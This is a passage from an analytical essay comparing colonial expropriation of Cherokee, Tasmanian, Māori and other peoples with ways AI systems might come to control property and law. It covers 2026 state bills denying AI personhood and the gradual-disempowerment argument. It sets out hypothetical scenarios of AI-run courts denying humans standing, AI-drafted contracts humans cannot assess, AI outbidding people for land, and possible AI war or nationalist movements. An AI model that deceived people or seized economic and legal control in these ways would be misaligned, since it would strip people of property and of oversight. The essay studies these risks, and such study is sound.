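Assadi thinks expropriation is more likely between groups that do not share a legal system. But the Cherokee shared much of a legal system with the United States. They had treaties, as he notes, and their side won in the Supreme Court in *Worcester*. The government still removed them and recorded the removal as a voluntary sale.

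Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a profitable total expropriation, but a poor guide to AI because the gap in technology was enormous and the Tasmanians and the settlers had never shared a property system. He is wrong to claim that negotiation was impossible because there were no Tasmanian authorities. George Augustus Robinson negotiated with the survivors, and some of them later appealed to the agreement they believed they had made. British law also counted the Tasmanians as subjects, but Assadi is right that the colony never recognised their ownership of land. Humans would start from a much stronger position, because the law already recognises their titles and AI systems would be joining a property system that people built.

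New Zealand is a better test of whether sharing a property system protects the weaker side. From 1865 Māori received land titles from a colonial court, and they could sell, sue and vote. They still lost most of the North Island, largely through sales.

In the AXRP interview, Filan pointed out that even Jefferson's plan involved taking land, and asked whether Assadi expected a war that would wipe out, say, 10 per cent of human property. Assadi thought this much more likely if people denied AI systems property. Humans might then "end up like the Cherokees", with less than they were supposed to get but still something. He did not rule out AI nationalist movements either. The Cherokee comparison is a larger concession than it sounds, because the Cherokee lost all their land in the east, and most of what they received in exchange was broken up two generations later.

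### Who owns and who judges in 2026

No AI system can own property in its own name today. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that wherever the law has settled the question, it treats AI systems as objects, which have no rights or duties. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib describes them as property that belongs to the companies that make them or to other owners.

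Some American states have tried to make this permanent. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) records that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such bills, and that Tennessee did so in April 2026. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin specifically bar AI systems from owning property.

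These laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in future cases. They would also block Salib and Goldstein's proposal in those states. But they do not settle whether AI agents can run a corporation, which is a legal person and can own land, so an AI system might control property that it could not own.

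AI systems have so far played a modest part in making and applying law, and in each of the following cases a person still had to adopt the result. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. The ordinance's sponsor revealed ChatGPT's role only after it became law. The same year a Colombian judge quoted ChatGPT's answers in a ruling on an autistic boy's medical costs. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws. That November the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no oral hearing, with a human arbitrator reviewing each award.

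*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this human role could become a formality. Politicians might still vote on every law while relying on AI systems to recommend it, write it and explain existing law. If AI systems also interpreted the law, it might become so complex that nobody could understand it without their help.

They also argue that governments have to avoid giving orders that too many of their soldiers and police would refuse. Some colonial officials did refuse, such as the commandant Troupeau, who governed his district without ever using the indigénat. A government that replaced its officials with AI systems would lose this check unless someone built it into the AI.

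### Five colonial devices

The writers on AI discuss only one or two of the colonial legal devices directly, so applying them to human property is mostly inference.

The crudest way to take people's property lawfully would be to deny them standing, as judges did to the Cherokee Nation in 1831. An AI-run court would need the power to declare that humans had no right to be heard, and enforcers who would still act on its judgments. International human rights law guarantees everyone recognition as a person before the law. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) explain that a state can dissolve a corporation because the state created it, but cannot revoke a human being's fundamental rights. They add that states can still block access to those rights by refusing to recognise someone's legal identity.

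Even a court that let people sue could deny them a fair chance to defend their property. It could give them only an hour to appeal, or accept only filings too complex for a human to prepare. For now, human judges and constitutional guarantees of a fair hearing are obstacles to such rules.

Human owners would face a single buyer only if the law barred them from selling to anyone else, or if AI-run buyers did not bid against one another. A legislature elected by humans is unlikely to bar such sales. Antitrust law forbids buyers to agree on prices, and California strengthened its own in October 2025 by banning the use of a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, according to LexisNexis' *CA's Ban on Algorithmic Price Fixing & More* (2025). Courts would find it harder to stop separate AI systems that learned to keep prices down without agreeing to. Human owners could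 still sell to each other or refuse to sell, but refusing is difficult for someone who has no wages and needs the money.

The nearest equivalent to New Zealand's Native Land Court would be a law requiring owners to prove their titles again, perhaps to enter them in a registry designed for AI traders. AI systems would have to persuade lawmakers to pass the law and would then have to decide the disputes themselves. Small owners would suffer most, because a hearing costs as much for a small property as for a large one. If defending a title cost $5,000, that would be 5 per cent of the value of a $100,000 plot but only 0.05 per cent of the value of a $10 million estate.

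People who own land today are better protected than Māori were in 1865. Most owners in rich countries hold individual titles in a public register, and many constitutions require compensation if the government takes their land. AI could also make legal help much cheaper, so owners would be less likely to lose land because of legal costs.

Humans could most plausibly lose their property through agreements they cannot assess, because this would need no new law. AI systems already draft contracts, and courts generally hold people to terms they signed without reading. Assadi, discussing agreements between AI systems, notes that if the parties built another AI system to enforce their agreement, the less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect that system properly. This difficulty would be worse for humans.

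Human judges can refuse to enforce a deceptive or grossly unfair contract, though only if they can work out what it does. Someone could ask another AI system to check the contract, but would then have to trust that system, as Lobengula had to trust the missionary who interpreted the Rudd Concession.

Humans and AI systems already have separate legal statuses, but the AI systems' status is currently the inferior one. A second legal code might also develop without any hostility to humans. AI systems that made thousands of deals a second might need faster courts and enforcement, while human property stayed under the older, slower law. This would become dangerous if humans could no longer influence both codes, as Algerian Muslims could not when settlers held most of the elected seats. Only humans can vote now, but AI Frontiers warns that if AI systems could vote, one company could copy them to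 create very large numbers of voters.

### Losing influence without a seizure

People could keep every legal right they have now and still lose most of what their property is worth to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments also need people as taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems replaced people in all these roles, a government would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This already happens to a lesser degree in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their people and can more easily ignore them.

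Kulveit and colleagues describe a less severe outcome in which humans stay rich by today's standards but control a shrinking share of the economy. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America today, who have new ways to make and share their art but little influence over the states they live in. In their more severe outcome, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

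Suppose a couple's savings would cover 40 years of rent at today's price. The savings grow by 5 per cent a year, while rents rise by 15 per cent because AI companies want the land for data centres and power stations. After ten years the savings would cover only about 16 years of rent, even if the couple had spent none of them. If they owned their home instead, the rise would make them richer, but a tax based on the home's market value would quadruple in those ten years. They might have to sell, without anyone having broken a law. Many Native Americans lost their allotments through unpaid taxes in much the same way.

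Shares in AI companies might rise in value as fast as rents, so people who owned enough shares could keep up. Most people own few shares or none, and would depend on the government to redistribute some of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people more dependent on the state just as the state needed them less.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, offered a precedent in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly missed out on the wealth from industry. Its political power declined later. Parliament introduced a new tax on inherited estates in 1894 and ended the House of Lords' power to block tax bills in 1911. The precedent is fairly reassuring because many of the families stayed rich, but the industrialists were not competing with them for food or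 electricity.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers and governments still needed people, much of the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe would disappear.

They suggest several remedies, including limits on what AI systems can own, but expect these to be stopgaps because companies would profit from evading them. Assadi, who wants AI systems to own property, compares denying them rights to slavery. He cites the revolution in Haiti. In 1804, after independence, Haiti's first ruler ordered the killing of the French who remained there.
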